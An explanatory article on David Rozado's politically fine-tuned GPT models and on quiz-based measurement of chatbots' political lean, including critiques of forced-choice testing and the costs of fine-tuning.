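# David Rozado's RightWingGPT, LeftWingGPT and DepolarizingGPT experiments

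## What Rozado found in ChatGPT, and the two tools he used

RightWingGPT, LeftWingGPT and DepolarizingGPT are three language models that David Rozado, a computer scientist in New Zealand, made in 2023 by briefly training existing OpenAI models further on political text he chose. On political quizzes, the first scored on the right, the second on the left and the third near the centre. Rozado put the computing cost of RightWingGPT, the earliest, at under $300. He meant it to show how cheaply someone can set a language model's politics.

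Rozado grew up in Spain, took a doctorate in Madrid and moved to Dunedin in 2015 to teach at Otago Polytechnic. Munro's 2025 newspaper profile, *Raising AI*, gives his post there as associate professor, and the University of Buckingham's *Mr David Rozado* page also lists him as an honorary research fellow. He had published on bias in language software in 2020, and thought that researchers had studied sex and race bias closely but neglected political bias. So when ChatGPT appeared, testing it was "an obvious next step", he told Kearns in *Q+A*, an interview for the news site Campus Reform.

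Rozado was a 2023–24 faculty fellow at Heterodox Academy, an association that promotes "viewpoint diversity" in universities, according to its *David Rozado* page. The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank in New York, has published his reports on AI. Readers who suspect that these ties influenced his results can check ChatGPT's full answers, which he posted as *Responses of ChatGPT to 15 political orientation tests* (2023).

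### Fifteen quizzes

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within a week Rozado had given it four political orientation tests, questionnaires that turn answers to political questions into a position on one or more scales. He reported in *Where Does ChatGPT Fall on the Political Compass?* (2022) that all four rated its answers left-leaning. About two weeks later he ran the tests again, and the answers had moved towards the centre. He reported this shift on three of the four tests in his newsletter, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT has left-wing bias*, but on only two in his later paper. Rozado suspected that OpenAI was correcting the model, and he welcomed it.

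A third and larger round of tests, mostly on the version of 9 January 2023, contradicted that reading. For *The Political Biases of ChatGPT* (2023), Rozado used fifteen tests, fourteen in English and one in Spanish. He typed each question into the chat, often adding "please choose one of the following" and the list of permitted answers, and then entered ChatGPT's reply in the online quiz. Fourteen of the fifteen tests rated the answers left-leaning, and the other, the Nolan Test, rated them moderate.

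The quizzes do not share a scale, so their results carry different labels. The Political Compass placed ChatGPT in the "left-libertarian quadrant", the Pew Research Center's quiz classed it as "establishment liberal", and ISideWith matched it with the Democratic and Green parties. The answers behind these labels are easier to judge. Rozado (2023) reports in *Danger in the Machine* that ChatGPT opposed the death penalty, favoured more immigration and higher taxes on the wealthy, and said people who refuse to work should still be entitled to unemployment benefits. When he asked it outright about its politics, it usually replied that it had none and was only giving neutral, factual information.

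The fourteen left-leaning results out of fifteen amount to fewer than fourteen separate confirmations. Six of the fifteen quizzes come from a single website, IDRlabs, and two of those six are the English and Spanish versions of one political coordinates test. The Pew result comes from an older version of ChatGPT, from 15 December, because the January version refused some of the questions. The wording of the replies also varied between tries. Rozado got "Disagree" in response to "The freer the market, the freer the people", while a writer for the British magazine UnHerd got "Strongly disagree" within days of him. Both answers lean left, but a quiz scores them differently. Rozado saw only mild variation when he retook tests, but he could not retake many because he was working by hand and under OpenAI's usage limits.

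The evidence for the direction of ChatGPT's lean is stronger than the evidence for its size. German researchers had meanwhile run preregistered experiments in which they gave ChatGPT 630 political statements from two voting-advice applications and the Political Compass. They too found a left-libertarian profile, as The Decoder noted.

Both groups measured the answers ChatGPT gave when a questioner pressed it to choose. Many users never do this, and without that pressure ChatGPT often answered political questions by saying that it could not take a stance, a response that no quiz offers as an option.

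### How a quiz turns answers into a score

Suppose a quiz includes the invented statement "The government should raise taxes on high incomes." Strong agreement earns −2 points, agreement −1, disagreement +1 and strong disagreement +2, where negative points indicate the left. For a statement that the right would endorse, the signs flip. The quiz adds up the points and divides by the largest possible total. With ten statements, the total can range from −20 to +20, so a person with a total of −12 scores −0.6 on a scale from −1 to +1. A quiz with two axes, such as economic and social, keeps a total for each and reports a quadrant.

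The arithmetic is simple, but choosing the statements and the points for each answer involves political judgment. Those choices determine where zero lies, which need not be where the average voter stands in any country. Rozado himself later acknowledged in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, a January 2025 report, that such tests have calibration biases of their own, and he counted the forced choice among fixed answers as a further problem.

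A score near zero is also ambiguous. For example, two people might agree with the same four invented statements, one mildly and one strongly.

| Statement | Mild answers | Strong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Raise taxes on high incomes | −1 | −2 |
| Bring back the death penalty | +1 | +2 |
| Raise the minimum wage | −1 | −2 |
| Cut immigration sharply | +1 | +2 |
| Total | 0 | 0 |

The person on the right of the table is a recognisable kind of voter, left on money and right on crime and borders, and hardly a moderate. Yet both people get the same total. Averaging the size of their answers, ignoring the signs, distinguishes them, giving 1 for the first person and 2 for the second. Reading the individual answers would also show the difference. Anyone who trains a model to be centrist and then reports a centre score, as Rozado did with DepolarizingGPT, should also make one of these checks for the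 reader.

Language models can reach the middle by either route. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) describes a case of cancelling. It put Swiss referendum proposals to a set of models, and two of them, Grok and Mistral, voted no about as often on progressive proposals as on conservative ones. The paper interprets this as aversion to change rather than ideology. Similarly, a model that rejects every statement on a quiz with equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing statements scores zero, the midpoint.

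A Swedish study shows the other route. According to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), researchers had six models write about 148,000 texts on 107 issues and compared them with the positions of the parties in that autumn's election. Most models were usually near the Swedish middle. GPT, the model behind ChatGPT, stood out because its texts were mostly neutral and balanced, which is moderation in the ordinary sense. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, deviated strongly on migration, crime and gender.

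Rozado's short 2025 update, *New results of state of the art LLMs*, found that the leading models still came out left of centre on four popular quizzes, with Grok-3 closer to the middle. In the study above, Grok was the outlier. The two studies used different model versions, countries and tasks, and it is hard to say how much each contributes to the different results. But "centre" plainly depends on the test, so a finding that a model leans left is incomplete unless it names the test.

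### Where the lean might have come from

A chatbot is trained in several stages, and each could affect its political leanings. Developers first train a base model only to predict the next piece of text, using an enormous collection of documents. If given a question, a base model may answer it or write three more questions, because either could plausibly come next. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and chat, partly on examples of good answers and partly on people's ratings of its replies. The result is a conversational model such as ChatGPT.

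In December 2022 Rozado thought the first stage was the most likely cause. He reasoned that the text came from the internet, that news organisations, universities and social media platforms probably dominated it, and that most professionals in those institutions lean left. He supported the last claim with surveys of journalists and professors and with figures on political donations by Twitter staff. His guess is reasonable, but the surveys covered people who write, and nobody outside OpenAI had examined the text that went into the model.

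The second possible cause was the human raters. Rozado credits the idea to the AI researcher Álvaro Barbero Jiménez, who pointed out that if the raters did not represent wider society, their preferences could have passed into the model through their scores. OpenAI's instructions to the raters could have had the same effect even if the group was representative. By March 2023 Rozado had added another possible cause, the design decisions of ChatGPT's makers, including its filters, whether or not anyone intended a political result.

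He did not claim to know which of these was at work. "No one outside OpenAI can know for sure," he told Kearns, because the company had not disclosed the training data or the details of the method. He called for outside auditors with access to both. When a model's maker publishes the base version, outsiders can give the same quizzes to it and to the conversational model built on it. If only the conversational model shows the lean, the lean came from the later stages of training. Rozado tried this in *The political preferences of LLMs* (2024) and found no left lean in five base models, but they answered the questions so incoherently that he called the result inconclusive. He was still unsure in 2025, when he told Munro that the preferences might enter at any stage, or might arise as a model extrapolates from its training text in ways nobody fully understands.

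Later evidence suggests that there is more than one cause. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, had 19 models describe 3,991 politically prominent people and then judged how favourable each description was. The results differed between models from Arabic countries, China, Russia and the West, and also with the language of the prompt. American models differed significantly from one another over progressive values. Despite the paper's title, the first two patterns fit the training-text explanation quite well, since models from different regions probably learn from different mixtures of text, and a prompt in another language draws on different parts of it. The split among American companies is harder to explain that way if they all use much the same internet text, and looks more like a result of the companies' own choices.

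### Supervised fine-tuning

Without access to ChatGPT's training, Rozado could still retrain a related model to see how far the political leaning of its answers would shift. He used supervised fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on example prompts paired with the desired answers.

It starts from the weights, the billions of numbers that earlier training has already set and that determine what the model produces. A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During fine-tuning the computer feeds in a prompt together with the wanted answer and reads off how probable the model made each token of that answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Then it computes the loss, a number that is large when the wanted answer was improbable:

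$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ to $y_T$ are the tokens of the target answer, $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before token $t$, and $\theta$ represents the weights. The loss is minus the sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens.

If the desired answer is three tokens long and the model assigns them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, the whole answer has a probability of 0.04 and the loss, using natural logarithms, is about 3.2. The computer calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this over all the examples, often several times. If the three probabilities rise to 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, the answer's probability is about 0.43 and the loss falls to about 0.84.

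The formula has no term for truth or politics. Training on a socialist answer uses the same arithmetic as training on a libertarian answer to the same prompt, and only the direction in which the weights change is different. Training also affects the answers to other prompts, because the same weights produce them all. A model trained on a few hundred conservative answers about taxes and policing may well give a conservative answer to a question about the army.

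Fine-tuning costs little because the model has little left to learn. A model trained from scratch starts with random weights and has to learn grammar, facts and how to argue from the text alone. A finished model has already learned these, along with the standard arguments of both left and right, which were common in its training text. Fine-tuning only has to make one set of arguments more probable than the other. Rozado describes this as transfer learning, which means reusing a general model's knowledge for a special purpose, with a fraction of the original data and computing power.

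In a model of fixed size, each token takes about the same amount of arithmetic whether it appears early or late in training. If the original training covers 300 billion tokens and the fine-tuning covers 1,000 answers of 200 tokens each, the original training takes roughly 1.5 million times as much arithmetic as the fine-tuning. With five passes over the answers, it still takes about 300,000 times as much. The model's owner has already paid for the original training, and in early 2023 OpenAI was selling fine-tuning to outside customers through its programming interface.

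## RightWingGPT, February and March 2023

In February 2023 Rozado used that service to build RightWingGPT, a model meant to answer political questions in roughly the opposite way to ChatGPT. He announced it in his newsletter and described it again on 14 March in *Danger in the Machine*, his brief for the Manhattan Institute. Kearns reported that he built it to illustrate "that politically aligned AI systems are dangerous".

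### A mirror image of ChatGPT

Conservatives disagree on many issues, so Rozado had to choose which conservative views to train the model to express. He chose support for the traditional family and Christian morality, and opposition to drug legalisation. The economic views were support for low taxes and free markets, and distrust of regulation. In foreign policy, he chose support for military intervention abroad, a larger defence budget and independence from the UN Security Council. He also wanted the model to express reflexive patriotism and a willingness, which he labelled authoritarianism, to give up some civil liberties for protection from crime and terrorism.

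He explained this mixture using a political map, as described in *RightWingGPT*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. The map's horizontal axis runs from the economic left (negative) to the right (positive), and its vertical axis runs from libertarian (negative) to authoritarian (positive). Folding the map along the line y = −x, from the upper left to the lower right, should place ChatGPT roughly on top of RightWingGPT.

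Folding along that line swaps the two coordinates and flips both signs:

$$(x, y) \mapsto (-y, -x)$$

Suppose ChatGPT sits at (−6, −5), a hypothetical position in the left-libertarian quadrant. Folding the chart along the diagonal from upper left to lower right moves it to (5, 6), in the right-authoritarian quadrant. Folding along the vertical axis instead would move it to (6, −5), in the right-libertarian quadrant, where a model would disagree with ChatGPT about taxes but agree about marijuana. ChatGPT had favoured legal marijuana, sexual liberation and lower military spending, so a model that contradicted it on every issue had to take restrictive positions on drugs and sex and support higher military spending.

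The fold turns ChatGPT's distance from the centre on economics into RightWingGPT's distance on authority, and vice versa. A chatbot at (−6, −5) folds to (5, 6), which is close to its exact opposite, (6, 5). But a chatbot at (−8, −2) would fold to (2, 8), barely right-wing on economics and extremely authoritarian. ChatGPT's two scores were probably similar enough for this not to matter. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow* (2024), a critical review of quiz-based tests of language models, lists a study by Rutinowski and colleagues that placed ChatGPT at around (−6, −6).

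A commenter on the technology news site Slashdot, responding to *Researcher Builds 'RightWingGPT' To Highlight Potential Bias In AI Systems*, complained that Rozado had personally defined what "conservative" means. He had, which limits what readers can infer from the model's name. He based its target political position on ChatGPT's, and a survey of conservative voters might well have produced a different target.

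### The model and the training data

Rozado described the model he started from inconsistently. In the newsletter he called it a davinci model "from the GPT 3 family", but in the brief he placed davinci in the GPT-3.5 family. GPT-3 is almost certainly right. *Fine-Tuning the models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes OpenAI documentation that offered fine-tuning only for the original davinci, curie, babbage and ada models. OpenAI's *Pricing* (2023), a price list from March 2023, lists the same four names under fine-tuning. When OpenAI opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023, it described davinci as one of the original GPT-3 base models. Rozado may have confused davinci with text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model that he used to prepare his data but could not have fine-tuned.

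Rozado started with the original davinci, a base model without the later training that produced ChatGPT. It had no settled habit of answering political questions, and giving it one may have been easier than reversing the views of a left-leaning chatbot. He later repeated the exercise on gpt-3.5-turbo, a conversational model, and wrote in 2024 that the davinci version had given similar results.

The training data combined 354 right-leaning answers to questions from 11 political orientation tests with longer answers to open political questions and comments. Rozado curated both sets by hand. He took some of the content from views common among Republican voters and some from conservative intellectuals, including the economists Thomas Sowell and Milton Friedman, the magazine editor William F. Buckley and the philosopher Roger Scruton. These men's views did not all match RightWingGPT's, since Friedman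 and, eventually, Buckley argued for legalising drugs.

The number of long answers is unclear. The figure is 489 in the newsletter post, which the forum thread *The Crazy Years* quotes at length, and 224 in the brief. Rozado may have cut the set between the two texts, or he may have counted differently, since the 489 are answers to "questions/comments" and the 224 are answers to questions only.

Rozado then enlarged the set with synthetic data by having a language model, text-davinci-003, rephrase the prompts and answers until he had 5,282 pairs. That is about six or nine pairs for every original, depending on which count of long answers is right. Rewording helps a model recognise a question however someone phrases it, but it adds no opinions, so RightWingGPT's political content still came from somewhere between 578 and 843 answers that one person had selected.

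### Did it learn politics or quizzes?

Rozado gave the finished model political orientation tests and reported that it consistently preferred right-of-centre answers. He said these tests were different from the ones he had used in training. This matters because a model trained on a test's right-wing answers can score on the right by reproducing them.

Testing RightWingGPT on quizzes outside its training data may not have been enough to show a broader change in its politics. Rozado had used 15 tests on ChatGPT, and if the 11 in the training data came from that collection, only four remained. Nearly all political quizzes also ask about taxes, crime, the army and sexual morality, and offer similar scales of agreement. After a few thousand examples, a model could learn just to pick the conservative option whenever a list of options follows a political statement. It would then score as conservative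 on any new quiz, even though its essay on rent control might be much the same as before.

The long answers in the training data make this less likely, because they taught the model to argue as well as to choose multiple-choice answers. Rozado also let some people he had selected talk to it in a private demonstration, and all of them agreed that it leaned right. But he did not report how many people took part or whether they knew what he had built. Someone who is told they are talking to RightWingGPT expects conservative answers. It would have been a better check, and would have taken little effort, to mix its replies with those of ChatGPT and davinci without fine-tuning, remove the labels and ask people to sort them.

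Rozado's brief shows the quiz results in a chart beside ChatGPT's, with sample conversations. It has no table of scores, no margin of error and no account of how much the answers varied when he asked again or changed the wording. Other researchers soon tested for such variation. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow* describes a 2023 study by Feng and colleagues that tried six paraphrases of the statements and ran each prompt ten times. The chart also lacks the most useful comparison, davinci before the training. RightWingGPT was trained from davinci, so comparing it with ChatGPT doesn't show how far the training moved it.

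Later work makes a broad shift more believable. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) describes versions of GPT-4.1, a much newer OpenAI model, that researchers had fine-tuned only on economic material that was slanted right, slanted left or balanced. The slanted versions gave extreme answers on subjects far from economics. The right-leaning one attributed remaining racial disparities mainly to skills and preferences rather than discrimination, and left-leaning versions showed openness to political violence. These examples show that partisan training on one subject can affect answers well beyond it. They are the most extreme ones, though, and come from a different model and different data, so they cannot establish what happened inside RightWingGPT.

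### What $300 paid for

Rozado says the computing for trying out, training and testing the system cost less than $300. OpenAI's prices make this plausible. In March 2023 it charged $0.03 per 1,000 tokens to train davinci, counting the tokens again on each pass through the data, and $0.12 per 1,000 to use the trained model. Rephrasing text with its instruction-trained davinci cost $0.02 per 1,000.

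The possible bill below assumes an average of 200 tokens per pair, four training passes and 2,000 test questions. All three numbers are invented.

| Step | Tokens | Price per 1,000 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing (text read and written) | 2.1 million | $0.02 | $42 |
| Training | 4.2 million | $0.03 | $127 |
| Testing | 0.4 million | $0.12 | $48 |
| Total | 6.7 million | | $217 |

That leaves about $80 for failed attempts. Many quiz answers are only a few words long, so the actual pairs may have been shorter and the cost lower.

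The word "computational" matters because the $300 covers only computing, but it tended to be dropped as the story spread. Manhattan Institute's *New Report Finds Bias in ChatGPT* (2023), the press release for the brief, kept it. Fox News' *Get ready for RightWingGPT and LeftWingGPT* also described the cost accurately, as "$300 spent on cloud computing". The New York Times extract on Slashdot left out the qualification, saying that Rozado had spent "only about $300" by avoiding the expense of building a chatbot from scratch.

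The largest cost left out is that of developing the model itself. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that developing GPT-3 used up about $4 million worth of computing hardware, not counting staff and energy. Hardware made up 47 to 64% of the total cost in the four models they examined, which would put GPT-3's total between $6 million and $9 million. OpenAI was recovering that money through small payments from thousands of customers, including Rozado.

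The computing cost also excludes Rozado's own work. If each of the 489 long answers took ten minutes to find, edit and check, the work took about 80 hours, which at almost any professional wage would cost more than the computing. A campaign that wanted its own chatbot would have to pay someone to do this work.

Rozado could not afford to run the model for the public. OpenAI charged $0.12 per 1,000 tokens for a fine-tuned davinci, sixty times the price of gpt-3.5-turbo, the model it was then selling for chat. A visitor who used 2,000 tokens would cost him 24 cents. Ten thousand such visitors would cost $2,400, eight times what it cost to make the model.

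So the figure is a sound answer to the narrow question of what a person with the skill and time would have had to pay OpenAI for a working model of this kind. Steering was cheap in that sense, but only for as long as OpenAI chose to sell it. In July 2023, OpenAI announced in *GPT-4 API general availability* that it would retire davinci the following January, and customers who wanted to keep their fine-tuned versions had to train replacements on other models. Nobody can now retest the first RightWingGPT through OpenAI. Newcomers can't repeat the exercise there with a current model either, because in May 2026 OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it.

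### The New York Times trial

Rozado never released RightWingGPT to the public, though he offered access to researchers who asked. News of it still spread. The comment at Marginal Revolution was "Told you people that this was coming," and The Fulcrum, a news site, later listed The New York Times, Wired and Fox News among the outlets that had taken an interest in his work. Most of this coverage repeated what Rozado had written, but the Times asked to try the model.

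The reporters had been told to expect conservative answers, and they got them. According to the extract on Slashdot, RightWingGPT spoke glowingly of free-market capitalism and acknowledged systemic racism much less readily than ChatGPT did. Compared with the quizzes and the private demonstration, these free conversations with outsiders are better evidence that the training had changed more than the model's choice among fixed options.

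The model also played down the consequences of climate change to the reporters and at times made incorrect or misleading statements. When they pressed it on sensitive topics or right-wing conspiracy theories, it produced misinformation that fitted right-wing thinking. Nothing in Rozado's design called for this, since his list of traits consists of values and policies, none of which requires a false belief about the climate. He had also tried to choose respectable material. He told Fox News, when he was already working on the successor models, "We avoided sources with deranged viewpoints."

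Some of the errors probably had nothing to do with politics. Language models of that period often made things up, as Rozado complained of ChatGPT, and a base model such as davinci had not been trained to avoid it. The reporters were also pushing the model. No one has compared its answers with those of plain davinci and a version with left-wing training on the same questions, so it is unclear how much the fine-tuning contributed to the errors.

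Still, the errors leaned the same way as the opinions. This is to be expected, because political arguments contain factual premises. An answer opposing a carbon tax will usually give a reason. It may be an economic estimate that the tax would cost too much, or a poor scientific claim that warming will do little harm. The two often appear together in the internet text that davinci had learned from, so training that makes opposition to the tax more probable is likely to make both arguments more probable, even if the examples contain only the economic one. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, a model trained on right-leaning economics was asked about the work of the political scientist Charles Murray, and its answer included the claim that genetic differences explain most of the gap between Black and White IQ scores. The evidence does not support that claim, and unmodified GPT-4.1 gave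 a dismissive answer about Murray's research.

This is awkward for a principle that Rozado sets out in the same brief. He holds that an AI system may properly assert that vaccines do not cause autism, because the evidence settles the matter, but should not take sides on normative questions such as abortion or the death penalty, which facts alone cannot settle because they depend on values. The distinction is sensible in theory but, judging by RightWingGPT, harder to maintain in training, at least with a few hundred opinions and no examples of where to stop. Rozado reported only the results of political quizzes. A more careful builder could also test the model's factual accuracy and add training answers that accept the science of warming but oppose the tax on other grounds.

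## Three models and one chatbot, 2023 to 2025

After hearing about RightWingGPT, Steve McIntosh proposed to Rozado that they build a model to reduce polarization. McIntosh is a political philosopher who co-founded a think tank, the Institute for Cultural Evolution, in 2013. When the two men spoke to Fox News in 2023, they were planning two more models, LeftWingGPT and DepolarizingGPT, and a website combining all three. McIntosh hoped to stop chatbots from "polarizing America further as social media has done." He expected to launch the site in July, and it was online by 18 January 2024, when Rozado consulted it for a paper.

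### Three answers to every prompt

The website is named after its third model. Below, "DepolarizingGPT" means the model and "the chatbot" means the website. A visitor types a question, such as whether Congress should have term limits. LeftWingGPT answers from the left, RightWingGPT from the right, and DepolarizingGPT from a position its makers call "integrating".

In *How artificial intelligence can be used to reduce polarization*, an op-ed for The Fulcrum, Rozado and McIntosh presented this format as an alternative to claiming neutrality. They argued that bias always exists, so a chatbot should offer responsible answers from several positions instead of denying that it has one. The labels help because they show visitors which way each answer leans. But visitors don't have to read all three answers, and committed partisans can read only the one they already agree with.

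The two men used "depolarizing" to describe answers that "transcend centrism" by combining the values of three American worldviews, which McIntosh calls progressive, modernist and traditional. They did not mean answers halfway between the parties. McIntosh's institute used the same method to write what it calls "win-win-win" policy proposals.

In an invented dispute, the left wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour and the right wants none. A compromise would be $10. An integrating answer would start from the value behind each demand, perhaps that full-time workers should not be poor and that small firms should be free to hire, and might then propose topping up low wages from taxes. That answer is more interesting than $10, but it still favors one side, because people who want lower public spending lose. Rozado and McIntosh accepted that such a solution may not completely satisfy everyone. They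 also admitted that some of the model's depolarizing answers "inevitably fall short" of the goal, but did not estimate how many.

McIntosh's *Announcing an Update to DepolarizingGPT The 3-Answer Political AI Chatbot* reported that the chatbot's integrating answer had switched since launch to GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. The site was apparently still running in May 2025, when Gurteen's *Rethinking political talk* (2025) recommended it to blog readers. It is unclear whether it still runs in late 2026.

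### What went into the models

Rozado described the training in *The political preferences of LLMs*, which the journal PLOS ONE published in July 2024. He started all three models from gpt-3.5-turbo and made two passes over each set of training text.

| Model | Snippets of text | Tokens | Tokens per snippet |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeftWingGPT | 34,434 | 7.6 million | 221 |
| RightWingGPT | 31,848 | 6.8 million | 214 |
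| DepolarizingGPT | 14,293 | 17.1 million | 1,196 |

For LeftWingGPT he used articles from magazines such as The Atlantic and The New Yorker, and extracts from books by writers such as the environmentalist Bill McKibben and the economist Joseph Stiglitz. For the new RightWingGPT he used National Review, The American Conservative and books by authors including Thomas Sowell and Roger Scruton, both of whom he had used for the first version. He took the magazines' political labels from AllSides, a company that rates media bias. DepolarizingGPT's text came from McIntosh's institute and his book *Developmental Politics*.

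Rozado added synthetic data to each set by having gpt-3.5-turbo write left-leaning, right-leaning or depolarizing answers to political questions. He doesn't say what share of the total was synthetic, but for DepolarizingGPT it was probably large. A 100,000-word book is roughly 130,000 tokens, so 17.1 million tokens would fill about 130 books, far more than a small think tank is likely to have published in ten years. Alternatively, the examples may have repeated the same long passages, which would also help explain why the snippets were more than five times as long as those for the partisan models.

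The second RightWingGPT had about six times as many training examples as the first, which had 5,282. More importantly, Rozado had curated the original answers for the first model by hand, but he told Fox News that he had automated the process for the new ones. He therefore no longer judged each answer himself, though he still chose the magazines and authors.

The cost of training also rose, from less than $300 for the first model to roughly $1,000 each for LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT, based on the combined figure of about $2,000 that Mowshowitz (2024) gave in *How Chatbots became Political*, an essay for The New York Times. Two passes over both data sets come to 28.8 million tokens, which would have cost about $860 at OpenAI's March 2023 rate for training davinci, so the $2,000 probably also paid for failed attempts, synthetic text or testing. That figure doesn't include DepolarizingGPT,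 whose data set had more tokens than the other two combined. Rozado's paper gives no price and mentions only "modest compute".

### Eleven quizzes and twenty-four chatbots

The three models take up a small part of the paper. Rozado's main study gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 conversational models, ten times each, between December 2023 and January 2024. Instead of typing the questions by hand as before, he used a program that sent each one in a fresh conversation, with the permitted answers and a request to choose. He then used gpt-3.5-turbo to decide which permitted answer each free-text reply amounted to, a step called stance detection. Rozado checked 119 of these decisions himself and agreed with 93% of them.

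Most tests placed most models left of centre. On the Political Compass, which runs from −10 to +10 on both axes, the models averaged −3.69 on economics and −4.19 on the social axis, where negative means libertarian. Only the Nolan Test rated most of them centrist. A year earlier, it was also the only one of fifteen tests to rate ChatGPT moderate. Because it gave a different result from the others both times, its questions or scoring probably explain the difference, though Rozado left the matter open.

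The five base models scored near the centre, but their scores were mostly indistinguishable from those Rozado simulated by choosing answers at random. About 42% of the base models' replies were not valid answers. Rozado's own reading of the rest often differed from the program's, and the two agreed on only 56% of the 110 replies he sampled. A base model's score near the centre may therefore contain no political information.

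After retraining, RightWingGPT scored on the right, LeftWingGPT on the left, and DepolarizingGPT closer to neutral on average, as Rozado had intended. He had tested GPT-3.5 on the same quizzes, so the study has a baseline that his 2023 brief lacked, but the text gives no figures for how far each model moved.

This result shows that supervised fine-tuning can give a conversational model a political lean. Rozado acknowledges that it cannot show that fine-tuning gave ChatGPT its lean. A model could acquire a political preference in the first stage of training that becomes visible only after later training teaches it to answer questions, even if that later training is politically neutral.

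Rozado also considered whether other companies' models had picked up ChatGPT's political lean by training on text it had written, but he doubted that this could explain every model he tested. His own experiment gives another reason for caution. RightWingGPT leaned right even though gpt-3.5-turbo wrote part of its training text, so text written by a model doesn't have to carry that model's lean, at least when someone has asked for the opposite.

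### The spinning arrow

All of these results depend on quizzes. In February 2024, Paul Röttger and colleagues published the sharpest criticism of that method, *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow*. They found that 10 of the 12 earlier studies that gave language models the Political Compass test pushed the models to pick one of its four answers, none of which is neutral.

They first gave ten models the test's 62 statements and its list of answers without instructing them to choose one. Four of the models never gave a valid answer, and one version of GPT-3.5 gave only one. In 95 of 100 sampled invalid replies, the model stressed that it could not hold an opinion, and in 63 it gave arguments for both sides. They argued that if a model takes a side only when forced to, the side it picks is poor evidence about the model.

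They then gave the two models that answered most readily under pressure ten versions of the opening question, all with nearly the same meaning. When they asked GPT-3.5 how it "perceives" the statements, it scored (−1.5, −1.9), with the economic score first. When they asked it to "state" its opinion, it scored (−3.2, −4.4). That gap is wider than the one between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the Political Compass website's 2020 chart. Across the ten wordings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements.

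Rozado replied in the published version of his paper. For each model and test, he had computed the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean:

$$\text{CV} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu} \times 100\%$$

Rozado's median coefficient of variation was 8.03% in absolute terms, and 6.7% for the conversational models alone, although he had varied the wording around the questions at random. A model that averages −4 with a standard deviation of 0.32, for example, has a coefficient of 8%. He argued that results this consistent were not arbitrary.

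The two findings conflict less than they seem to because the experiments varied the wording differently. Röttger and colleagues used one wording for the whole test, so its effect built up over all 62 statements. Rozado drew a new wording for every question, so the effects largely cancelled out within each run. If using one wording throughout typically shifts the score by one point, drawing a new one for each of 62 questions would typically shift it by about $1/\sqrt{62}$, or 0.13 points, assuming that the effects are independent. Rozado's low figure therefore shows that scores are repeatable when averaged over many wordings, but it doesn't show this for scores from a single wording.

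Rozado has the stronger argument about the direction of the models' political lean. Röttger and colleagues tested two models with the ten wordings, and both stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant every time. Their exact positions within that quadrant are much less certain, which is a problem for anyone who uses quiz scores to rank similar models.

Rozado conceded more on forced choice, calling that objection "more valid", and it applies to his own procedure. When a model declined to choose, the program asked again, up to ten times, and used the first valid answer. GPT-4 gave an invalid response 33% of the time, mostly by saying that it had no political preferences, and none of those replies counted towards its score. Rozado repeated the experiment without the request to choose and found little change in the conversational models' results, but he kept the list of permitted answers. He recommended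 that future studies examine long, open-ended answers instead.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* also describes an internal evaluation, with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, designed to resemble real use. In 2026 The Washington Post tested whether popular chatbots gave balanced responses on controversial political issues. According to Hindi's summary of the results in *Are AI chatbots politically biased* (2026), ChatGPT most often presented left-leaning arguments, while Gemini presented both left-leaning and right-leaning ones.

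### Beyond the quizzes

In *An Analysis of AI Political Preferences from a European Perspective*, Rozado asked models for policy recommendations for the European Union, and more than 80% of the replies contained left-leaning proposals. In his January 2025 report for the Manhattan Institute, he used four methods to measure 20 conversational models, six base models, LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT.

The first measure was vocabulary. Rozado searched the speeches of the US Congress from 2010 to 2022 for two-word phrases that one party used much more than the other, and kept 1,000 for each. Democrats favoured "gun violence" and "minimum wage", Republicans "balanced budget" and "southern border". He then had each model write policy recommendations on 27 topics and comments on 290 public figures, over 5,000 texts in all, and counted the phrases. The score compares two distances:

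$$s = \text{JSD}(P, D) - \text{JSD}(P, R)$$

Here $P$ is the model's pattern of phrase use, and $D$ and $R$ are the Democrats' and Republicans' patterns. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when two patterns are identical and grows as they become more different. A negative score means the model's phrase use is closer to the Democrats'. Rozado tested the method on a million news articles from 48 outlets, and the scores correlated strongly (0.80) with AllSides' ratings of the same outlets.

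For the second and third measures, he used another OpenAI model, gpt-4o-mini, as the judge. It labelled each policy recommendation left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning, and each comment on a public figure positive, neutral or negative. The accuracy of these measures depends on how well the model identifies the political centre. The fourth measure was a set of three familiar quizzes.

LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT leaned as intended on all four, and the combined ranking put them closer to the extremes than any other model. This largely settles a doubt about the first RightWingGPT, which might have learned little more than to pick the conservative option on a quiz. The later RightWingGPT also wrote right-leaning housing policy and warm words about Republican senators, which it couldn't have done with that skill alone.

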